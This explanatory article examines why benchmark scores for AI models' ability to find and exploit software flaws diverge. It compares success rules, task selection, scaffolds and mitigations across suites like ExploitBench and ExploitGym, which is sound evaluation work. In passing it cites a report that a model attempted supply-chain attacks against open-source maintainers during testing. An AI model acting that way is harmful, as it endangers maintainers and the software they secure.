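# Why published estimates of language model hacking ability disagree so widely

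## What is being measured and how far apart the results are

To measure how well a language model can hack, researchers give it software or a simulated network to attack and record how often the attack works. AI companies run these tests before they release a model. Universities, security firms and public bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own.

The results often conflict. Published success rates on hacking tests range from a few per cent to nearly 100%, and a single model can score near both ends. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so dangerous that it set up a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics answered that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of hacking tests and had been released without catastrophe. Two months later, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities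 overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the sceptics were not necessarily wrong, since some of the scores they relied on came from an earlier and weaker version of the model.

### A flaw, an exploit and an agent

A museum's program for printing visitor badges might set aside memory for a name of forty characters but never check the name's length. If someone types a longer name, the extra characters overwrite the adjacent memory and the program crashes. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use.

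A crash is often only a nuisance. An exploit is input or code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it should not allow, such as handing over the museum's visitor records. The worst outcome for the museum is arbitrary code execution, in which the program runs whatever code the attacker chooses. Getting from a crash to arbitrary code execution is usually the hard part. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "exploitation" for this step of turning a flaw into a concrete breach of security.

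Now suppose a researcher reports the flaw. The program's maintainers publish a corrected version, and the flaw gets a number and a short description in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, whose entries are known as CVEs. Any museum still running the old version remains exposed, and attackers can now read about the problem. Mitigations, which are standard defences that make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it, may still give the museum some protection. One mitigation changes where a program keeps its code and data each time it starts, so an attacker cannot know in advance where to find them. Another, the sandbox, isolates the program from the rest of the machine.

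A language model by itself only produces text, but attacking the badge program requires running commands, so testers put the model in a loop. The model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. A model run this way is called an agent. The software around it is called the scaffold, and consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory handling and the loop itself. Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's best performance, such as improving the scaffold or allowing more time.

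### Three abilities under one word

"Hacking" can mean finding a flaw, exploiting a flaw that somebody else has found, or carrying out an intrusion in several steps. In a museum, for example, finding a flaw could mean reading the badge program's code and noticing a missing check. Exploiting the flaw would mean starting with knowledge of the missing check and producing a working exploit. An intrusion might start at a visitor terminal and reach the payroll server by way of several machines, using several different weaknesses.

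A model can be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 real flaws without describing them to it. GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in a third of the cases but exploited only one of those.

The evidence for Mythos Preview is also lopsided, being firmer on building exploits than on finding flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It could not reach a firm view on the model's ability to find flaws. The number of serious CVEs from 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free model use for finding flaws,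 and older models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a code library that people and AI scanners had already searched heavily, and raised four false alarms.

### The kinds of test

Capture-the-flag (CTF) suites are the oldest kind of test. Each task is a staged puzzle that the agent solves by recovering a secret string, the flag. Cybench, a widely used suite, has 40 tasks from four human competitions. AISI's own suite has 95 tasks at four difficulty levels.

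In studies of known vulnerabilities, researchers install a version of real software that still contains a catalogued flaw, isolate it from the public internet, and have the agent attack it. They tell the agent about the flaw in a one-day setting, but leave the agent to find it in a zero-day setting. Besides the 15-flaw study with GPT-4, the best-known example is *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a set of 40 web application flaws.

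Exploit-development benchmarks start from a known flaw and measure whether the agent can turn it into a working exploit. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws, all in V8, and records how far the agent gets on a scale of 16 steps.

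Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the agent must carry out a whole attack, from first access to a final goal. They come closest to measuring the third ability. They are still easier to attack than a well-defended company because they have lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms, as AISI says of its own ranges.

Tests of pure discovery are rarer and hard to score. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) reports that the agents found 58 of 228 known flaws in its main evaluation. Across repeated runs, they also found 125 distinct defects still present in the September build of Windows. A score that counts only the known flaws leaves out those defects.

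### How far apart the results are

The most recent figure in the table below comes from Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range AISI has built. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. The dates are publication dates.

| Date | Model | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 15 known flaws, with descriptions | 87% | Fang and colleagues |
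| April 2024 | GPT-4 | The same 15 flaws, without descriptions | 7% | Fang and colleagues |
| March 2025 | GPT-4o | CVE-Bench, 40 web application flaws | Up to 13% | Zhu and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | ExploitBench, 41 flaws in V8 | 18 of 41 (44%) | Lee and Brumley |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | ExploitGym, 898 flaws | 157 of 898 (17%) | Wang and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cybench, 40 CTF tasks | Near the maximum | Epoch AI |
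| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy cyber range | 12 of 12 runs | Constantin |

Progress over time explains some of this. The first and last rows are more than two and a half years apart, and figures in this field become outdated quickly. Gooding (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra in September, four months after Mythos Preview led the field by a wide margin with 18 of 41. Range results changed just as quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) records that the two newer models succeeded in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

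However, time cannot explain the differences among the GPT-4 rows or among the Mythos Preview rows. The two GPT-4 results come from one study, and the three Mythos Preview results appeared within weeks of one another.

The gap between two models also depends on the test. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert CTF tasks, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 had 120 successes and Mythos Preview had 157. In ExploitBench's main set-up, GPT-5.5 did not reach arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while Mythos Preview reached it on 18.

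Even scores on the same benchmark can measure different things. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a CVE-Bench score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, eleven months after the original 13%. Much of that rise is surely real, but OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks and used the first version of the benchmark, which had design faults that a later version corrected. It is also unclear which setting the 13% refers to, because Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the one-day setting in their introduction and to the zero-day setting in their results.

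Estimates disagree partly because tests become too easy for the best models and have to be replaced. Cybench is now saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* described how several firms were building replacements, each of which measures something different. These separate the models somewhat better, but they add more scores that aren't comparable with the old ones.

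### What a score belongs to

Mythos Preview's 17% score depends on seven things: the model version, the tasks, the information the model is given, the scaffold, the budget, the number of attempts, and the scoring rule. Changing any of them can change the score, and measurements show by how much.

The version of a model being tested includes its safeguard settings. Wang and colleagues obtained GPT-5.5's 120 successes with OpenAI's safety filters switched off. With default filters and default prompting, every exploit attempt was blocked by the filters. AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and without its cyber safeguards, so the 12 out of 12 result applies to a system the public cannot use.

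The mix of tasks affects results within a benchmark as well as between benchmarks. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited about 21% of the flaws in ordinary programs and 6% of those in the Linux kernel. A version of the benchmark with a larger share of kernel flaws would have given the same model a lower overall score. Conditions on the target also affect results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

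The information agents are given often has a large effect on their success rate. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) reports 37 successes in 495 attempts (7.5%) when the agents had no example input that triggers the flaw, and 113 in 495 (22.8%) when they had one.

A change of scaffold can matter as much. In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4o succeeded 2.5% of the time in a scaffold designed for CTF tasks, and 13% of the time when several specialised agents worked as a team with a standard testing tool. The model, the flaws and the number of attempts were the same.

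The time limit can determine whether a model passes. ExploitGym's main experiment stops each task after two hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes, and its median run took 15.4 hours, so it would have scored 0 out of 12 under a two-hour limit.

Scoring rules differ in what counts as a success. Mythos Preview captured the flag in 226 ExploitGym tasks, but Wang and colleagues credited it with 157 because in the other 69 it used a different flaw from the one they had assigned.

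GPT-4's 87% success rate in 2024 counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. This measure is called pass@5, where pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time on average.

A reader can therefore compare two scores only when the other terms match or when someone has measured the effect of the difference. The kernel study meets the first condition because the added input is the only intended change between its two figures, so the gap between them is a fair estimate of that input's effect. The GPT-4 study is an example of the second. Fang and colleagues published the 40% alongside the 87%, so a reader comparing GPT-4 with a model that had one try per task can use the lower figure and then only has to account for the remaining terms.

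Comparing results within one benchmark is safer than comparing them across two, but the test setups can still differ. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview ran in Anthropic's own scaffold with some additional instructions, while GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's. The results of 157 and 120 therefore depend on both the model and the scaffold, and some unknown part of the gap may be due to the scaffolds.

In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of the field, Siddik (2026) judges results from different benchmarks "not directly comparable" because tasks, scaffolds and success criteria all differ. Mythos Preview's two exploit scores from May 2026 are an example. The model scored 44% on ExploitBench, where the targets had their standard mitigations switched on. It scored only 17% on another benchmark, where the mitigations were switched off, which would be expected to make the targets easier to exploit.

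## Check what counted as success

The success rule is the first thing to check in a published score, because the same work by an agent can score 0% under one rule and 100% under another. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 worked on 41 flaws in V8. It succeeded on all 41 if success means getting V8 to run the faulty code, on 27 if it means triggering the flaw, and on none if it means arbitrary code execution.

### Sixteen steps towards code execution

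Those counts come from ExploitBench. Lee and Brumley built it because earlier benchmarks only recorded pass or fail, often based on whether the program crashed, so they could not show where a failing agent got stuck. Each task uses one flaw that V8's developers have already fixed. The agent receives the source code of the faulty version, a short description of the flaw and the fix, but no input that triggers the flaw. It has 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one command, and can submit any number of attempts. Grading software runs each attempt on a clean copy of V8 that the agent cannot alter.

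Lee and Brumley grouped the 16 steps into five tiers and wrote an automatic check for each. The bottom tier is reaching the faulty code, which the grader confirms with a version of V8 that records which lines run. The next is triggering the flaw. To check this, the grader runs the attempt on the faulty and corrected versions of V8 and looks for a difference, such as a crash in only the faulty one.

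The middle tier is control over memory inside the V8 heap sandbox, a walled-off area that holds a web page's JavaScript objects. The next tier up is control over memory outside that area, which includes locating the program's code and data despite memory randomisation. The grader checks both tiers with small tests that have random answers, such as reading a number the grader has just placed in memory. The top tier is taking over the program, first by redirecting it to a random address and then by running the attacker's own code. To prove code execution, the attack must use a random value issued for that test to perform an operation that JavaScript in V8 cannot normally perform.

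The grader runs the tests in three rounds, each with a different memory layout, and gives credit only if the attack passes all three. An audit of the runs found 429 submissions with a hard-coded memory address. None earned credit, because the addresses change from round to round.

The table covers four of the nine models. It shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a given stage in the main set-up, pooling three runs per flaw.

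| What counts as success | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggering the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 23 |
| Controlling memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Controlling memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirecting the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arbitrary code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

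The top row measures little skill, because the agent has the correction in front of it and can find the faulty lines mostly by reading. Lee and Brumley treat this stage as a floor. Scores still vary widely across the remaining rows, from 66% to zero for GPT-5.5 and from 90% to 44% for Mythos Preview. The order of the models also changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes last of the four at triggering flaws but second at controlling memory inside the sandbox.

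Triggering a flaw also comes early. On the flaws where Mythos Preview reached code execution, it could usually read and write memory inside the sandbox by about turn 60 and finished between turns 110 and 200. A test that ends when the model triggers a crash would have stopped before most of that work.

A fourth way to score the same benchmark is to average the number of steps completed. On Lee and Brumley's public leaderboard of 18 May 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 of 16 steps without coaching prompts, less than twice the 5.51 that GPT-5.5 averaged in OpenAI's own tool. But Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 flaws, about ten times as many as GPT-5.5, which achieved it on 2. (The 21 is higher than the 18 in the table because it pools ordinary and coached runs.) An average gives the same weight to reaching the faulty code as to taking over the program, so it makes weak and strong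 models look more alike.

Sources disagree about who ran these tests. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and passed the results and transcripts to the benchmark's developers, who verified them. This matters less for the scores because grading was automatic, but it is still relevant when comparing Claude with other models.

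### Any route, or the assigned flaw

ExploitGym starts the agent further along, with an input that already triggers a flaw. Wang and colleagues took 520 flaws from 161 ordinary software projects, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. For each one, the agent also gets the source code, the compiled program and a description, but by default not the fix. It then attacks a running copy of the software to read a protected flag, which requires running code with privileges the system should never have granted.

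Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120, with a single two-hour attempt per task and the mitigations off. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54 and the other four models on 15 or fewer. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the kernel tasks, 22 to 12, but worse on the other two groups.

Some failures occurred because the model refused the task or stopped early, so they are weak evidence about its skill. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons. Opus 4.7 often stopped after concluding that a flaw was impossible to exploit, and it succeeded 7 times, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6.

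The success counts exclude any flag that an agent captured through a flaw other than the one it was assigned. This rule removes 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 flags and 90 of GPT-5.5's 210, which widens Mythos Preview's lead from 8% to 31%.

Wang and colleagues read the transcripts and found two ways that agents ended up pursuing a flaw other than the one assigned. More often, an agent studying the assigned flaw noticed a more useful one nearby and switched to it. Less often, an agent concluded that it could not use the assigned flaw and looked for another, by reading the source code or, in a few cases, by feeding the program many generated inputs until something broke.

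No simple program can tell which flaw an exploit relied on, so Wang and colleagues had other AI agents decide. Each judge saw the full record of the run, the exploit and the description of the assigned flaw. To test the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 59 successful runs and settled their disagreements. They dropped one run that neither could decide, which left 30 that had used the assigned flaw and 28 that had not. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the human label on all 58. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly credited the other two exploits, which had used a different flaw.

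Both judges scored every run for most models, and people settled the disagreements. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. It is the more lenient of the two judges and comes from the same company as both models. The effect is probably small. The Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits it should have rejected. If it made mistakes at the same rate on Mythos Preview's 226 flags, about five of the model's 157 successes would be wrongly credited. Even at three times that rate, Mythos Preview would stay ahead of GPT-5.5, which had 120 successes.

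Later reports do not always make clear which rule they use. In June 2026 Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gave GPT-5.5 a score of 25.95% on ExploitGym. GPT-5.5's counts in the May experiment work out to 13.4% for assigned flaws and 23.4% for flags. The June figure looks more like a flag count, but more time or a different scaffold could also have raised it. Someone who compared it with Mythos Preview's 17% would conclude that GPT-5.5 was the better model, although GPT-5.5 was behind under both rules in the May experiment.

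### The same exploits with mitigations on

Wang and colleagues next switched the standard mitigations back on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview's 157 successes fell to 45: from 107 to 25 in ordinary programs, from 38 to 17 in V8 and from 12 to 3 in the kernel. GPT-5.5 went from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4 from 54 to 3. The other models had no successes left.

| What counts as success on ExploitGym | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
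|---|---|---|
| Capturing the flag by any route | 226 (25%) | 210 (23%) |
| Capturing it through the assigned flaw | 157 (17%) | 120 (13%) |
| Doing so again with mitigations on | 45 (5%) | 21 (2%) |

The percentages are shares of all 898 tasks. Mythos Preview retried only 157 of them with mitigations on, so the last row is not a score for the whole benchmark under those conditions. The 741 tasks it didn't retry include 69 where it had captured the flag by another route, and some of those exploits might also have worked with mitigations on.

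The mitigations may not have caused all 112 losses, because agents do not repeat all their successes. On the 18 ExploitBench flaws where Mythos Preview reached code execution, it typically did so in two runs out of three. A rerun of the 157 tasks with the mitigations still off would probably have produced some losses too, and isolating the effect of the mitigations would require that rerun.

The 5% is also low partly because it is a percentage of all the tasks, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task. All the models together, including some six-hour runs, solved 239 tasks, and Mythos Preview's 45 are 19% of those.

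### When a crash is enough

*CyberGym* (2025) has a much more lenient rule for success. For each of 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects, the agent reads a description of the flaw and the uncorrected code, then has to write an input that reproduces the flaw, normally by making the program crash. ExploitGym drew mainly on the same collection for its ordinary programs, but it gives the agent the triggering input at the start, which is roughly what the agent has to produce to succeed on CyberGym.

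This was deliberate. Zhun Wang, who worked on both, said in Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) that CyberGym was meant to test vulnerability discovery and analysis. People misread a CyberGym score when they treat it as a measure of how well a model can attack.

The best models now score close together on CyberGym. According to Neowin, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 specialised for security work, scored 85.6% there, less than four points above GPT-5.5's 81.8%. On ExploitGym it scored 39.5%, more than thirteen points above GPT-5.5's 25.95%.

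The rule matters even more in comparisons of Claude Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview. *Section 3* summarises part of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview and gives both models' CyberGym scores. *Firefox 147* summarises another part, on a test in which the models tried to exploit crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine with the browser's process sandbox removed. Each model had 250 trials, and Anthropic recorded both partial and full successes. The table shows these results beside the ExploitGym counts.

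| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing the flaw | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | Partial or full success | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| Firefox 147 | Full code execution | 0.8% | 72.4% |
| ExploitGym | Capturing the flag by any route | 4% | 25% |
| ExploitGym | Capturing it through the assigned flaw | 2% | 17% |

Mythos Preview scores a quarter higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on CyberGym, but achieves full code execution in Firefox 90 times as often. The tasks differ between these rows, so the definition of success doesn't explain the whole gap. But the two Firefox rows come from the same trials, and Mythos Preview's advantage grows from under six times to 90 times when only full code execution counts as success. Part of that increase comes from Opus 4.6's small number of successes. Its 0.8% is two trials out of 250, so one more or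 fewer would change the ratio a great deal.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in an internal test. It ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level severity scale. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also caused ten crashes in the most severe grade, which means full control over what the program does next, while the older models caused none.

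*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) scores the same runs at four stages, so differences in tasks can't explain the gaps between the scores. The agent has to find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and then fix it. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a crash on 24.9% of 615 tasks. On 21.9%, its fix also stopped that crash, and on 19.2%, the fixed program still passed its ordinary tests. On only 7.6%, the fix also stopped the crash from the benchmark's own reference input, which shows that the agent had found the flaw the benchmark's designers had in mind.

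The last requirement removes more than half of the remaining runs and changes the ranking. GPT-5.2-Codex led on crashes with 30.2%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 29.6% and Opus 4.5. At the final stage, Opus 4.5 was first with 7.6%, while GPT-5.2-Codex had 6.5% and Gemini 3 Pro had 5.0%. Some of the excluded runs may have found and repaired a different real flaw, which is the same problem as with the extra flags in ExploitGym.

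### Partial credit for unfinished attacks

CTF tasks are usually scored by whether the agent captures the flag, which is of little use when every model fails. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested ten fairly cheap models on ten challenges, each a complete virtual machine to break into. In preliminary tests, no agent captured a root flag, which requires full control of the machine. They therefore divided each challenge into checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or getting a first foothold, and scored each agent by the share it passed. The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, averaged 35%, and the weakest averaged 5%.

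The 35% is a share of checkpoints reached, not of challenges solved. Every checkpoint counts equally, so a model could collect a fair number of points through competent preparation without coming close to taking over a machine. Most of the progress came in the first 20 steps of a run, after which agents tended to repeat failed commands or start again.

The checkpoints are also open to dispute. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took them from published solutions, so an agent that finds another way in might pass fewer checkpoints, although they saw no such case in the runs they checked by hand. Deciding whether an agent has passed a checkpoint also takes judgement. Human raters reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.78 on 60 runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the full set of runs, one language model summarised the record and another marked the checkpoints.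 The best pair of models reached a kappa of 0.72 against the human raters. When one particular model wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance whichever model did the marking, probably because the summaries had lost or distorted the evidence.

ExploitBench avoids this by giving partial credit only for things a program can test. The drawback is that its top-level check is specific to V8, so a benchmark for other software would need a new one.

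### Which rule to trust

Crash counts can mislead because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, triggering a flaw does not show that an attacker could do any harm with it. Models also reach the maximum score early. Epoch AI attributes part of the confusion over whether GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview to nearly saturated benchmarks, since the large gap in their ability to build exploits showed up only once ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared.

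Counting crashes can also understate a model's ability. Some flaws in V8's compiler make it produce wrong code without an obvious crash, so a crash test misses them. In one ExploitGym task, the supplied input crashed only a debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error in the normal one. GPT-5.4 still turned the flaw into code execution, though it could not do so with the mitigations turned back on.

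That last failure is a good reason to test against defended software. Anthropic said that some earlier Firefox exploits by Claude worked only because the test environment lacked some of the browser's security features, and that Firefox's layered defences would have stopped them. A success rate on undefended software mostly measures attacks that would fail in practice. Anthropic added that people do find flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox, and that an exploit like Claude's is one necessary part of a complete attack. Success on undefended software is therefore still worth knowing about, but it does not measure the chance of a real break-in.

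Even code execution on a defended target falls short of that. Lee and Brumley leave out everything an attacker would have to do afterwards, such as evading security software and keeping access, and they do not test whether an exploit works when the attacker is unsure which version the victim runs. Benchmarks also differ in what they count as code execution. ExploitGym accepts any route that gets a privileged helper program to reveal the flag, while ExploitBench accepts only the attacker's own code running in V8's main thread, three times out of three. Lee and Brumley themselves consider ExploitGym's check better for counting how many flaws lead to some form of code execution.

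The best argument for the lower steps is that scores on them rise first. In May 2026 all eight publicly available models scored zero for code execution in ExploitBench's main set-up. By September GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score. Worried about contamination, OpenAI built a second set from 20 newer V8 flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. On either set, anyone who had followed only code execution in public models would have seen zeros and then, four months later, a serious capability. The middle steps gave some warning. Cheng and colleagues found that no Claude model before Opus 4.6 made any progress on controlling memory inside the sandbox, and by May five of the eight public models could do it, or had at least begun to, on ten or more flaws.

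The intermediate counts are more useful than the final one for forecasting, and the defended result is the relevant one for judging present danger. Anthropic seems to have accepted that no single rule for counting success is enough, since its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the Firefox test and the graded crashes in open-source programs.

Whether to count unintended routes depends on what the estimate is for. A software maintainer who wants to know how urgent a particular flaw is needs the 157, because an exploit that used a different flaw doesn't show that this one can be exploited. Someone worried about break-ins has more reason to use the 226, since an attacker can use any flaw that works. Wang and colleagues keep the stricter count as their main result but regard the extra flags as an important sign of ability in their own right. However, the programs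 are old versions with published flaws, and an agent may have remembered one of those flaws from its training data, so memory could explain part of the difference between 157 and 226.

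## Check which tasks were chosen

A model's success rate can depend heavily on which tasks the researchers chose. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 40 hacking puzzles, and the best model solved 17.5% of them. Without hints, no model solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. All eight models would have scored zero if the test had included only those harder puzzles, and every score would have been higher if it had left them out.

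Some developers choose tasks that models do badly on. Turing, a company that supplies security tasks for AI models, keeps a task only if leading models such as GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro have a pass@4 of 25% or less on it. It makes easier tasks harder or throws them out. Those models therefore score low on the remaining tasks partly because of how the tasks were chosen.

Selection can also push scores up. Anthropic built the SCONE-Bench benchmark from 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, so every contract had a usable weakness. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability it was tested on. The same model scored 17% on ExploitGym, where nobody had checked in advance that each flaw could be exploited.

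### Three suites of hacking puzzles

Three public CTF suites appear often in published results, and they are aimed at very different skill levels. InterCode-CTF takes all its tasks from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's competition for high-school students. Its authors needed 3.5 minutes on average to solve a task, and models' scores rose steeply as researchers improved the software around the models. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) uses tasks from CSAW, a university-level competition that students at New York University organise. Cybench takes its 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and miscellaneous problems.

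The suites also grade difficulty in different ways. InterCode-CTF and the NYU set use the points that organisers gave each task before anyone had tried it, so their grades are predictions of difficulty. For Cybench, Zhang and colleagues used first-solve time, which is how long the fastest team took in the original competition and ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They judged a task with the top difficulty rating in the NYU set to be about as hard as a Cybench task with a first-solve time of 45 minutes. This is their opinion of a rival benchmark, and the NYU tasks have no first-solve times to check it against.

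First-solve time predicted the 2024 results well. At least one model solved 73% of the tasks with times of 11 minutes or less, and none solved a task with a longer time. But the measure is rough, because the fastest team's time depends on who entered and which task they tried first. Zhang and colleagues also found times from different competitions difficult to compare directly. And a task can be slow for people because it needs a clever idea or because it needs hours of dull work, which may not be difficult for a model.

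By June 2026 Mythos Preview was close to the maximum score on Cybench. The competitions' organisers had published detailed solutions, which may account for some of the rise in scores. For the NYU set, Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results includes only OpenAI's scores on a filtered part of the set. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks and that by late 2025 his team considered the benchmarks "totally saturated". Slater's firm sells AI-driven attack testing, so he has a commercial reason to say this, but Epoch AI reached much the same view of Cybench and CyberGym. High Cybench scores can no longer help someone choose between two leading models, though a low score is still informative about a small or cheap model.

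### What fits in a container

Testers usually run each target in a container, a sealed package that holds a program and everything it needs. A benchmark can include a flaw only if someone can get the vulnerable version running again, confirm that the flaw is there, and repeat this easily for every run. Many competition tasks fail this requirement. Zhang and colleagues found that some were too complex to rebuild or solve, often because they needed many files and servers. They wrote a solution script for each of their 40 tasks and set up an automatic check that the script still works.

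The filter is stricter for real software. Anyone can download and rebuild an old version of an open-source program, but an outsider cannot rebuild a cloud service, and an old commercial product may need a licence or particular hardware. The flaws that pass it therefore tend to be easy to trigger and to be in open-source programs that run on one machine. ExploitGym, ExploitBench and CyberGym all consist of flaws in open-source software. The Windows kernel study is an exception.

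Defences can be hard to rebuild too. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in its Zero Energy range, AISI switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature did not work well on simulated machines.

The choice of tasks could bias the scores in either direction, so readers can't apply a standard correction. A small program with one known flaw is probably an easier target than a large company's interconnected systems. But V8 and the Linux kernel are among the most heavily tested programs, and a neglected commercial product could well be easier to break than either.

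### Subsets that keep the benchmark's name

OpenAI runs CVE-Bench on 34 of its 40 environments, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on those 34. Its score on the full benchmark would be 76.5% if it failed all six of the others and 91.5% if it solved them all. Leaving out the six could therefore have raised OpenAI's figure by as much as 13.5 points.

OpenAI's standard CTF test is a filtered subset of the NYU set, and OpenAI usually runs only the hardest tier. It calls that tier "Professional", while Zhang and colleagues class the whole NYU set as university-level, so difficulty labels aren't comparable between sources. OpenAI also rebuilt the test between its o3 and GPT-5 models. Epoch AI keeps the results from before and after the change separate, and a chart that joined them would combine scores from two different tests.

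AISI's CTF suite has the same problem in a milder form. Its four tiers are technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Epoch AI treats each tier as a separate benchmark, so "AISI's CTF score" could mean the score on any of the four.

### The highest score anyone could get

Some flaws do not permit code execution, however skilled the attacker is. The ExploitGym team estimated, in correspondence with Epoch AI, that 60 to 70% of its 898 flaws permit it with the mitigations off. Epoch AI took 65% as the maximum achievable score, or about 584 tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, about 27% of that maximum.

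| Assumed share of flaws that permit code execution | Achievable tasks | Mythos Preview's 157 successes as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 898 | 17% |
| 70% | 629 | 25% |
| 65% | 584 | 27% |
| 60% | 539 | 29% |

The ceiling affects how much scores can still rise, but not the ratio between two models' scores on the same benchmark, because both scores are divided by the same number. noze gives GPT-6 Astra's ExploitGym score as 42.4%. If OpenAI used the original scoring rule, that is about 65% of the achievable tasks, so the benchmark is much closer to saturation than it would be if every task were achievable.

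The 60 to 70% figure is an estimate, and it does not come with a list of the impossible tasks. Together, the models in the original experiment solved 239 tasks. If 584 are achievable, no model solved the other 345 or so. Those tasks may have been hard, or the estimate may be too high. The estimate also doesn't apply with the mitigations on, since fewer flaws are exploitable then.

Ceilings help to explain why Mythos Preview scored 44% on ExploitBench but only 17% on ExploitGym. ExploitBench contains only flaws known or strongly suspected to permit code execution, while ExploitGym has no such filter. The mix of software explains only a small part of the gap, because Mythos Preview succeeded on just 38 (21%) of ExploitGym's 185 V8 flaws. If the 65% ceiling also applies to V8, it succeeded on about 32% of the achievable ones. The remaining gap may come from other differences in set-up, such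 as ExploitBench's description of the fix and its three runs per flaw.

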